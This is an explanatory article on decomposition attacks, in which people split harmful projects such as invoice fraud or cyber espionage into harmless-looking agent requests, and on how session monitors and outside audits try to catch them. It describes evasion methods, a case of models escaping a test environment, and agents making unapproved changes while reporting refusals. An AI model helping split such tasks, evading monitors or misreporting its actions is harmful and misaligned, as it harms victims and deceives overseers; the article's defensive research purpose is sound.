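# Monitoring long multi-step AI tasks for harms that no single step reveals

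## How a harmful task can be built from harmless-looking steps

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads what has happened so far, takes one action with a tool such as a browser, a command line or an email account, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is finished. A single run can last for hours, but most safeguards judge one request or one conversation at a time. A person who wants help with a crime can exploit this by splitting the project into requests that each look like ordinary work, and giving them to one agent in turn or to several agents in separate conversations. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. To detect one, a defender has to collect evidence from many steps, and sometimes from many accounts, without blocking the far larger number of people doing legitimate work.

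### Basic terms

A step is a single message or tool call in an agent's work. A trajectory is the ordered record of all the steps in one run, including the results of tool calls. A session is one continuous conversation or run. An agent in a new session has no access to the previous one unless someone carries information over.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) explains that agents usually have two layers of defence. The first is training, which makes the model refuse some requests. The second is a monitor, a separate system that reads the agent's activity and flags or blocks what looks harmful. A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier steps, sessions or accounts and uses it in later judgements.

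Three numbers measure how well a monitor works. Suppose a company handles 10,000 sessions in a day, 100 of them harmful. Its monitor flags 80 of the harmful sessions and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 198 out of 9,900, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful: 80 out of 278, or about 29%.

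If only 10 of the 10,000 sessions are harmful, the same monitor, with the same recall and false positive rate, flags 8 harmful sessions and about 200 harmless ones, so its precision drops to roughly 4%. Misuse is much rarer in real traffic than in test sets, so a precision figure from a test set means little by itself. Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed false positive rate, which they cap at 10%. Even that cap is generous, since in this second example it would allow the monitor to flag almost a thousand harmless sessions a day.

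### One fraud, five office requests

Pramod and colleagues also give a formal definition. A user has a harmful goal *h* and splits it into a sequence of requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ. The sequence is a decomposition attack if two conditions hold:

*q*₁ ∪ *q*₂ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*, and *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i* from 1 to *k*.

The sign ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". All the requests together accomplish the goal, and no single request does.

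An invoice fraud makes this concrete. The fraudster wants a company to pay a false invoice into the fraudster's own bank account, and asks an agent for five things:

- **A.** a summary of which suppliers the company pays regularly;
- **B.** the name of the person who handles supplier invoices there;
- **C.** an invoice template in a particular layout;
- **D.** a short, polite letter announcing that a supplier has changed banks;
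- **E.** a schedule for sending some emails and logging the replies.

Here *k* is 5, and none of A to E moves any money. A supplier's own bookkeeper might ask for nearly the same things after a genuine change of bank. The two cases differ in who owns the new account, and none of the five requests contains that fact.

The formal definition allows requests that fall short of accomplishing *h* but still look so suspicious that an ordinary filter would catch them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) excludes such requests by setting stricter conditions for its test set of 253 harmful agent tasks, which includes invoice tampering. The whole task must be harmful and must need a sequence of dependent steps, none of which may be a harmful instruction when read alone. The task must also be too hard for a weak model without safeguards, because otherwise an attacker would use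 such a model without splitting the task.

Kothamasu and colleagues also show that splitting a task can hide its harm by separating an operation from the value that makes it harmful. For example, "add a backdated row to the audit log" is no longer a neutral instruction, as "add rows to a table" would be. They had a language model split each task into three to nine pieces, six on average, and showed the pieces one at a time to three guard models, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. The guards labelled about 97% of the pieces harmless. If the remaining 3% fell at random, about one in six six-piece attacks would still contain a flagged piece, which is weak protection against someone who can reword a request and try again.

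Agents also refuse less often when a harmful task arrives in pieces. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* (2025) reported an early test on 50 tasks in which splitting them cut the refusal rate of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, from 50% to 10%. Kothamasu and colleagues found the same pattern in newer agents, which refused whole tasks at high rates and the pieces at very low rates.

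The fraud is harder to see when the fraudster spreads the pieces out. If requests A to E are all in one session, one trajectory contains the whole scheme, and a monitor that reads all of it has everything the agent had. The fraudster can instead open a new session for each request and carry the results across. Each session then contains at most a fifth of the plan, although the provider could still connect the sessions through the account. If the fraudster uses five accounts, the provider loses that link too, and if the accounts are at different AI companies, no single company has all the pieces. A decomposition attack spread over several sessions or accounts is called a distributed attack, though some researchers use the term only when the pieces are in different accounts.

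### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than agents. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, July 2023) described mosaic prompts, in which a user requests permitted pieces of a forbidden text in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. The paper writes the forbidden text as *w* = *S*({*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ}), where each *e*ᵢ is a permitted piece and *S* is the structure that joins them. The filter checks each piece without access to *S* or the other pieces, so it can classify every output correctly and still let the user obtain *w*. The paper's example is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each of its functions also has innocent uses.

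In their most extreme case, a filter allows only two different answers, but a user can in principle let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and read out any forbidden text bit by bit. They concluded that filtering text is the wrong way to frame the problem, and that providers should borrow methods from computer security, such as access controls and user monitoring.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged the attack's weak point, which is that the user has to know *S*. Someone who asks a model for the alphabet and then spells out a forbidden recipe learns nothing, because they already had the recipe. In 2023 this limited what a novice could do, but it matters less now because software can supply the structure. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model make the plan and assign narrow tasks to stronger agents that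 never saw the overall goal. The weaker model solved none of a set of difficult security exercises alone, but solved between 37% and 40% with the stronger agents' help.

Glukhov and colleagues credit Isaac Asimov with a fictional version of splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking steps, in which several robots each perform an innocent-seeming part of a poisoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) draws a historical parallel with Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

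### What attackers have done

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known case, an operation that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The framework split each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning a system or checking whether a login worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The framework's control logic tracked the attack and combined the results from many sessions. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the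 tactical work and that humans made perhaps four to six decisions per campaign.

Besides splitting up the task, the operators falsely told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting the model to take part. The operators needed a cover story because the steps were less harmless than a letter about a change of bank. Scanning a stranger's network, for example, is innocent only if the owner has agreed to it.

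Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the campaign because the attack was sustained, and that its staff then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they identified them. Brown and colleagues describe the detection as stitching together evidence from separate agent sessions. That description fits the ten-day investigation better than it fits the first alarm. Anthropic does not explain which signal set off the alarm, and request volume alone may have triggered it, since at its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Volume would not expose a patient fraudster who made only five office requests.

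In *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group Talos studied prompt logs that coding agents had left on attackers' own machines. Talos found that attackers successfully split risky work across sessions and files, but often didn't need to. One of the most common methods was to claim ownership of the target system, and many attackers got the agents to comply by describing the job as a security competition or a search for paid bug reports.

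The most thorough use of task splitting in the logs was a toolkit called Hephaestus. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) credits the detailed analysis to Oasis Security. Hephaestus's builders defined more than a dozen agents with different roles and wrote 15 numbered playbooks, each for one stage of an intrusion. No agent had the full objective. The toolkit ran campaigns unattended over several months and compromised a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign that any model objected.

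Another of its cases shows that evidence can appear late even within a conversation. A user asked for help testing a home network against floods of traffic, and the model built the tool. Later prompts suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The model then began to refuse, but it had already delivered the basic tool.

These logs show that splitting a harmful task works on commercial models. Talos does not count how often each method appeared, so we can't tell from the logs how common splitting is. The logs also come from attackers careless enough to leave them where others could find them, so more careful attackers are probably missing from the sample.

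In September 2026 Anthropic published further cases that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One allows a rough comparison between open and disguised requests, because the same Iranian group made both. The group used free accounts across 16 single-person organisations to build malware and fake login pages, and broke the projects into harmless-looking web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards were less consistent once the group moved to fragments in later, smaller sessions, but gives no matching figure for those sessions. In a separate case, a group in Yemen that was writing guidance software for rockets spread the work so that no single session revealed the group's full intent. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests.

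The case most like the invoice fraud involved a procurement manager in Moscow who was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers. The manager used Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic remarks that each request seemed mundane. The purpose appeared elsewhere in the account's record, in briefings to a director that the manager had Claude write, which openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls.

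The operator of a network of fake dating apps ran more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and used models from several AI companies for different jobs. Any single exchange looked like ordinary role-play and showed neither the deception nor the payments.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it could only choose from those it had caught. No one knows how many decomposition attacks go unnoticed.

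### Misuse by people and failures of agents

In all these cases, a person wanted the harm and hid it from the agent. Long agent runs can also end badly when the user intends no harm, and the invoice example shows how these cases differ. An accounts agent that pays a supplier twice has made an error. If it gradually stops applying an approval rule over a long run, it has drifted from its instructions. If it obeys a command that an outsider hid in an incoming invoice, the outsider has carried out a prompt injection, and the user is the victim. Only the person who requests components A to E in order to steal money is misusing the agent through decomposition.

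A neighbouring field, AI control, treats the agent itself as the possible source of harm. Talos contrasts its own cases with a real incident of this kind from 2026, in which OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and compromised live systems during an approved test with relaxed safeguards, though no malicious user had asked them to.

Much of the research on monitors comes from AI control and only partly applies to decomposition attacks. An agent that pursues a hidden aim of its own has to act on that aim somewhere in its trajectory, and its written reasoning may give the aim away. In a decomposition attack, the attacker can keep the plan from the agent, whose reasoning may be entirely innocent because it was never told the goal. The attacker can also wait a week, open a new account or switch to another company's model. Experiments with agents that hide a side task can therefore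 show whether a monitor can piece together scattered evidence, but they show little about how a person will behave after being blocked.

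## What periodic evaluation by outside parties can and cannot establish

Periodic evaluation means testing or auditing at set times, such as before a release or once a year. An outside evaluator who visits an AI company in March will not catch a fraudster who sends five office requests in June. But the evaluator can check whether the company has safeguards that might catch the fraudster, and test how well they work against a staged attack. Illinois, the European Union and the White House now rely on some form of outside evaluation, although their rules mostly concern other dangers.

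### What testers and auditors do

Developers usually give outside testers access to one version of a model shortly before release. The testers send it requests through an API, the interface that programs use to query a model, and score the replies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluations have worked this way and that evaluators had no access to the developer's live internal systems, except in a few recent trials that placed them inside a company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous.

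Auditors read a company's policies, ask for records, interview staff and compare what the company does with what it has promised. For the invoice fraud, a tester would play the fraudster, send requests A to E and see whether the agent refuses any of them. An auditor would ask what happens after a monitor flags an account, who reads the alert, and whether anyone checks that account against others.

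The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's work by re-running its tests, reviewing their design or examining the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release. In robustness work, the assessor uses different methods, such as trying to get round the safeguards as a malicious user would. In supplementation, the assessor provides expertise the developer lacks, for instance in biological weapons.

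These purposes differ in how likely they are to expose a weakness against decomposition. If a developer has tested only single requests, an assessor who re-runs those tests will get the same reassuring result. A reviewer of the test design might notice the gap, since the Forum expects such reviewers to point out tests that cover factual knowledge but omit multi-step planning. An assessor who attacks the system with new methods could also measure how much the gap matters.

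### What the current rules require

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had transparency, safety and reporting duties for large developers, but neither requires a yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois audit rule applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must hire a third party to audit its compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets that description, whichever is later.

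To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, though the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

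Each company must write, publish and follow its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The auditor reports only whether the company has substantially done so and how good its internal controls are. The Act sets no performance standard, such as a minimum recall for misuse monitors. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This definition would cover a decomposition attack aimed at a biological weapon. It would exclude the invoice fraud, even though theft by false pretence is a listed crime, because the sum is too small and a person is directing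 the agent.

In the European Union, the main text is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may instead show by other means that they meet the EU's AI Act, whose rules for these models the European Commission could start enforcing on 2 August 2026. Appendix 3.5 of the Code commits signatories to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. A developer may skip the outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding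 whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code is more specific than the Illinois law about how to test. Evaluators should have enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is suitable for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Their efforts to draw out dangerous abilities must at least match those of the people likely to misuse the model. The appendix on testing doesn't name decomposition attacks, but Anthropic and Talos have both documented attackers who split up their tasks, so testers who want to match real misusers have good reason to split up theirs. The Code specifies the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, so ordinary fraud is again mostly outside its scope.

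The newest arrangement, in the United States, is also voluntary. On 3 December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) met officials from the White House's AI task force. According to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company promised to set up its own safety-monitoring team and appoint an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. The stated aim of the controls is to stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. That mainly describes agents that go wrong on their own, and it is unclear whether the auditors will look at misuse by customers.

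### The case for letting outsiders look

A company that reports on its own safeguards has reasons to make them look good, and even an honest company chooses what to report. Anthropic's published cases of misuse, for example, can only come from attacks it caught. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information would not solve this problem, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. If a provider published exactly what its misuse monitor looks for, attackers could work around it. A customer or legislator therefore has to rely on someone who can examine the monitor and keep its details secret, much as investors rely on financial auditors who read a company's private accounts.

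With enough access, an auditor could find out how much misuse a provider fails to notice, which the public record does not show. The earlier example of 10,000 sessions shows how hard this would be. The monitor missed 20 harmful sessions among the 9,722 it did not flag, so an auditor who reads 500 of the unflagged sessions at random should expect to find about one harmful session. If the fraudster has spread the pieces over five accounts, the auditor could read one of the harmful sessions and see only a request for an invoice template.

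Staged attacks are more efficient. If the auditor runs 200 known attacks through the live system and the monitor flags 160 of them, the auditor can estimate recall for attacks of that kind at 80%, plus or minus about six percentage points. The estimate doesn't cover attacks the auditor did not think of, but it is much better evidence than a provider's list of successes. If auditors staged the same attacks at several companies, with every monitor set to the same false positive rate, customers could also compare the results.

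That kind of comparison is still mostly a hope. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that assessors design their studies differently and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. It also says that few organisations can do this work, and that few people have both skill in testing AI and deep knowledge of a particular danger.

Because audits differ in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on information from the company and examines the whole organisation, whereas lower-level audits can establish mainly the properties of a particular system.

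- **Level 1** corresponds to the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- **Level 2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

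A level 1 auditor might therefore report how one version of an agent responded to staged frauds. At level 2, the auditor might also read the monitoring team's records and check whether the team follows up on alerts. The auditor could be confident that the company had not hidden or altered important records only at level 4. Any audit that a company commissions now will leave it some room to mislead.

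The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for developers, says that developers should give outside evaluators only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, want evaluators to have deep access to non-public information, under strict security. Each side has an interest in the position it takes. For decomposition attacks, the case for deep access is stronger, because an auditor can't estimate how many attacks a monitor misses without seeing activity that the monitor did not flag.

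An auditor's independence is also less secure than the title implies. The company being examined usually pays, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. They propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, a body that audits the auditors, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. The Illinois law's rules on payment and publication address part of the problem, but the company still chooses whom to hire.

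### Testing without the real users

An outside tester can examine the model but not the people who will use it. This matters more for decomposition than for most other kinds of misuse. A tester knows that something has gone wrong if an agent explains how to make nerve gas, but learns little if it completes all five office requests, because it should do the same for an honest bookkeeper. The harm depends on who owns the new bank account, and the account in a test has no real owner.

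*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. It argues that many of the most important behaviours of AI systems appear only after release, as people find new uses for a system and change their own behaviour in response to it. A deployed product also includes other models, data sources and outside services, so testing the model alone leaves out places where things can go wrong. This is a position paper without new experiments on misuse, but its argument fits the cases in the previous section. For example, no test of the model before release could have contained the briefings that revealed the Moscow procurement manager's purpose.

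Defenders of outside evaluation can answer that a tester can act as the user. The EU Code requires testing conditions to match the expected use of a model, including the tools it will have. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because a conclusion that holds for one component can be wrong for the whole system. They list deliberate misuse first among the four kinds of risk audits should cover.

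An outside tester can measure recall by staging frauds. A tester who stages 200 knows that all 200 are frauds, however they look to the monitor. This method doesn't work for the false positive rate, which depends on what honest users do. A tester can invent harmless sessions, but invented bookkeepers tend to be tidier than real ones. A monitor that flags none of the invented sessions may still flag many real people who paste in odd documents and change their minds. In the earlier example, a false positive rate of 4% instead of 2% would mean 396 wrongly flagged sessions a day instead of 198. To measure the rate properly, the evaluator needs a sample of real traffic, which only the provider can supply. An auditor with deep access could get one, but a tester with only an API key could not.

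### Testing a sequence instead of a single request

Safety tests have often presented an agent with one openly harmful task and recorded whether it refuses. A high refusal rate on such a test is weak evidence that the agent would resist a decomposition attack, in which the attacker splits the task into steps and never states it. Periodic evaluation can also test for these attacks, and Kothamasu and colleagues built the DecompBench test set to do so. They point out that earlier tests covered long conversations and the use of several tools, but did not explicitly cover decomposition attacks.

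The evaluation uses a graphical framework to design tasks that break down into realistic workflows, and a program called a decomposer splits each task for the agent. The agent receives the same harmful goal both whole and in pieces, so comparing the results shows the effect of splitting it.

The agents refused the pieces far less often than the whole tasks, and they often went on to accomplish the harmful goal without recognising it. The completed goals are more telling than the refusal rate because they show that the pieces still added up to the harm. A low refusal rate alone could mean that the pieces had become too harmless to be useful. An evaluator who tested only the whole tasks would have rated these agents well.

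DecompBench therefore shows that evaluators can test tasks split across several requests, though they usually test single requests. Its results depend on how well the decomposer splits tasks, so an agent may look safer against this program than it would against a patient and knowledgeable person. Refusal rates also do not measure any other defences the provider has, such as a stateful monitor that joins up the pieces afterwards.

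To test a stateful monitor, an evaluator has to behave like an attacker, which ordinary testing arrangements make difficult. An evaluator working from a single account that the developer set up for testing can't find out whether the developer would link five unrelated accounts. The EU Code also forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. This sensible rule stops developers from learning the test and preparing for it, but a stateful monitor works by storing and analysing what users do. An evaluator who wants to test one therefore has to give that permission and accept that the developer may learn something about the test.

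### How many runs are enough

An agent may refuse a request one day and carry out the same request the next. A tester who tries each attack only once may therefore miss a real weakness.

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how large this problem can be. The study concerns accidental damage during ordinary work, with nobody trying to misuse the agent. Khurdi ran nine models from six families on 20 tasks in simulated business software for customer service and IT support, for 2,128 runs in total. Most models attempted each task 8 or 16 times, starting from a fresh copy of the database each time. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state and recorded damage only if the agent had made an irreversible change that the task did not authorise. Failing the task did not by itself count as damage.

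Damage occurred in every model family, but no combination of model and task produced it on every run. Among the models Khurdi used to develop the method, 13 combinations produced damage at least once. On average, a single run of one of these combinations had an 80% chance of showing no damage. Khurdi then tried to confirm the result on three models not used in development, where the figure was 57.5%, from only five combinations. Khurdi had decided in advance that fewer than eight would be too few for a reliable answer, and so describes the result as underpowered, not as confirmation. The 80% is best read as a sign of how large the problem can be, since the figure may be quite different for other models and tasks.

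The clearest example is a task in which the agent may not make a change until an advisory board has approved it. The right thing to do is to stop and wait. The most capable model in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs, or about 16%. If every run has the same chance *p* of showing the problem, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs shows it is

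1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.16, a tester who runs the task once has an 84% chance of missing the problem. The chance of seeing it at least once is 94.8% after 17 runs and 95.7% after 18, so the tester needs 18 runs to meet the usual 95% standard. The table applies the same formula to other models' results on the approval task and, in the last row, to a hypothetical rate of 1%.

| Damaging runs | Rate per run | Chance that one run looks clean | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing damage |
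|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, 12 of 16 | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 12 of 32 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 of 32 | 16% | 84% | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, 4 of 32 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 1 of 16 | 6% | 94% | 47 |
| Invented example | 1% | 99% | 299 |

These rates are rough. Five damaging runs out of 32 are compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 33%, and if it is 5%, a tester would need 59 runs instead of 18. Khurdi also warns against ranking the models by these rates, because the models ran on different computing services.

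If *n* independent runs all come out clean, the same formula lets an evaluator say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. A hundred clean runs rule out rates above about 3%, but lower rates can still cause many harms because so many people use these systems. At a rate of 1%, an agent that attempted the same task 10,000 times would do damage about a hundred times.

Khurdi did not study attackers, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Suppose an agent completes a split-up fraud in 16% of attempts. A tester who tries it once will probably report that the agent resisted, but a fraudster who tries 18 times will almost certainly succeed at least once, and one success is enough. The fraudster's chances are lower if the provider notices the failed attempts and closes the account, but a test of the agent alone would not show whether the provider does this.

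Evaluators can meet this objection by running more tests. The EU Code already lists large samples, measures of statistical power and repeated runs under varied conditions as ways to show that an evaluation is sound, and it commits developers to giving evaluators enough computing budget for re-runs. The extra computation is manageable for automated tests. Running all 253 DecompBench tasks 18 times each would take 4,554 runs, or about 27,000 requests at an average of six pieces per task. Human testers with 20 business days could not do that by hand, and nobody can run enough tests to rule out very rare failures.

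More runs help only if the evaluator scores them correctly. In Khurdi's study, one model family made the forbidden change while saying it had refused. A person or model reading only the transcript would have counted those runs as safe refusals. Khurdi caught them because a program checked the database. An evaluator of decomposition attacks should likewise check whether the pieces together caused the harm, rather than rely on the agent's own account.

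### Attackers who adapt and systems that change

Evaluators test the attacks known at the time, and attackers then try others. The Frontier Model Forum admits that the most dangerous methods might be discovered only after release, when many different people probe a system. For example, a tester who copied the openly malicious requests of the Iranian group in Anthropic's cases would have reported a strong safeguard and missed the weakness that appeared when the group switched to fragmented requests.

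Developers can also adapt in ways that make a test less informative. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as an example of a company engineering its product to pass a test. The DecompBench dataset is public, which lets other researchers check the results, but a developer could also train a monitor to recognise those particular tasks. The monitor's score would then rise much more than its ability to recognise a new fraud. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, and an evaluator could keep some of the attacks secret for the same reason.

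A skilled evaluator can also adapt during the test by rewording requests the agent refuses and splitting the task differently. This gives a better picture than a fixed list of attacks, but the result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill and imagination. Outside evaluation is therefore better at finding weaknesses than at showing that a system has none. An evaluator who gets a fraud past every safeguard has found a real weakness, which remains until the developer fixes it, but if the evaluator fails, someone else may still succeed next month.

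A good result becomes less reliable over time even if no attacker does anything new, because developers update models and the software around them, and users find new uses for them. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Under the Illinois law, the next audit may be almost a year away. When a company releases a new or substantially modified model, the law requires a new public report but not a new audit. A large developer must state in that report how far outside evaluators were involved. The EU Code ties evaluation more closely to new models, but its exemption for similar or safer models depends on the developer's own comparison of the new model with the old one.

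An auditor can check some things once a year because they are unlikely to change from week to week, including whether a company employs people to read alerts, whether those people have the authority to close accounts, and whether the company links related accounts. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic in-depth audits for these. They also recommend reviews after major releases and serious incidents, automated checks on the parts that change fastest, and audit findings that expire when their assumptions no longer hold. A monitor's settings are among the fast-changing parts. An engineer can raise the alert threshold in an afternoon, perhaps because too many honest users have complained, and the recall that the auditor measured in March then no longer applies to the monitor running in June.

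## Watching a whole session instead of each step

Between audits, a provider needs a monitor that runs whenever the agent does. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents such a safeguard, reports that most guardrails in production judge one tool call at a time. A guardrail of that kind would read request D, the polite letter about a change of bank, with no record that the same user had just asked who handles the company's supplier invoices. A session monitor (or trajectory monitor) reads D together with everything before it.

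### The case for judging the trajectory

Pramod and colleagues put the case in terms of probability. Let *h* be the harmful goal, *m*ₜ the message at step *t*, and *τ*ₜ₋₁ the whole trajectory before it. In a successful decomposition attack,

P(*h* | *m*ₜ) ≈ 0, but P(*h* | *τ*ₜ₋₁, *m*ₜ) → 1.

Someone who has read the whole session may be almost certain of *h*, even though the latest message alone gives no reason to suspect it. If so, judging single steps better will not help much, because the evidence is in how the steps relate to each other.

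He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, tested this on a related problem, in which an outsider steers an agent away from the user's task. Every step used legitimate system tools, but the trajectory as a whole served an intruder's purpose, such as copying data out or deleting logs. When they scored single steps, the best of 27 combinations of nine measures and three language models reached an AUC of 73%. (AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one, so 50% is guessing.) When a model instead rated whole trajectories on how far the agent had strayed from its role, its goal and its evidence, the AUC on the same data rose to 97–99%.

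The method used by He and colleagues doesn't transfer directly to misuse, because it compares what the agent does with what the user authorised, and the fraudster authorised all five requests. A misuse monitor has to compare the session with a policy about harmful goals, which is a much vaguer standard.

### What to read, when to judge and what to score

Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by three design choices: its view, its cadence and its scoring function.

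The view is the part of the trajectory that the monitor reads. It can be the latest message alone, the whole session so far, or something in between, such as the user's messages and the tool results without the agent's replies. Another option uses two model calls. The first picks out at least five quotations that bear on whether the agent's behaviour is suspicious, and the second judges the behaviour from those quotations and the user's first message.

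Watching a whole session takes a lot of computation. A monitor that re-reads the session after each of *N* messages reads 1 + 2 + … + *N* = *N*(*N* + 1)/2 messages in total, which is 55 for a session of 10 messages and 20,100 for a session of 200. *AgentTrust* puts a typical session with Claude Code at more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. To reduce this work, it stores earlier judgements and re-reads only what has changed.

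Cadence is how often the monitor judges the session. It can do this after every message, only after the agent's messages, or only when the session is over. A monitor that runs only at the end can help an investigator, but it runs too late to stop a payment made during the session.

The scoring function determines what the monitor rates. It can rate the words, by judging what all the tasks so far seem meant to achieve, or it can rate the agent's latest action, with everything else as context. Pramod and colleagues compared these options using Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor. They measured recall while allowing at most 10% false positives.

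| What the monitor reads | What it scores | AUC, decomposition | Recall, decomposition | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message | The action | 0.904 | 78% | 0.921 |
| Whole session so far | The aim of the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 0.521 |
| Whole session so far | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 0.985 |
| Quotations from the session | Suspicion, from the quotations | 0.953 | 93% | 0.990 |

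Reading the whole session helped detect decomposition attacks with all nine monitor models compared. Whether the monitor scored words or actions made little difference on those attacks, but it made a large difference on prompt injection, where the monitor that scored words did barely better than guessing. Every trajectory in that test contained a planted malicious instruction, so the words looked equally bad whether the agent followed the instruction or ignored it. A monitor that scores words would have the same problem when an honest bookkeeper uploads an invoice containing a malicious instruction.

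A monitor that scores words can also rate refusals as suspicious. When the agent declined to continue because the requests looked like fraud, nine of the ten models running that monitor scored the refusal between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 for suspicion. Pramod and colleagues count flags on an agent that refuses at the first harmful step as false positives, since no harm followed. That is reasonable for a monitor meant to block the agent's actions, but less so for a provider looking for people who misuse the agent, because a fraudster refused at request E was still trying to misuse it and will probably reword the request.

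### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a session has 12 steps, and each is 1.5 times likelier under a harmful plan than under an honest one. The ratio for the whole session is the product of the ratios for the steps:

P(*s*₁, …, *s*₁₂ | harmful) / P(*s*₁, …, *s*₁₂ | honest) = 1.5¹² ≈ 130.

If one session in 100 is harmful, a single such step raises the probability of harm from 1% to about 1.5%, which is too little to act on. All 12 together raise it to about 57%. Real misuse is rarer, and if only one session in 1,000 is harmful, the same 12 steps raise the probability to about 11%. The result also depends heavily on the strength of each clue. With a ratio of 1.2 per step instead of 1.5, the product is only about 9.

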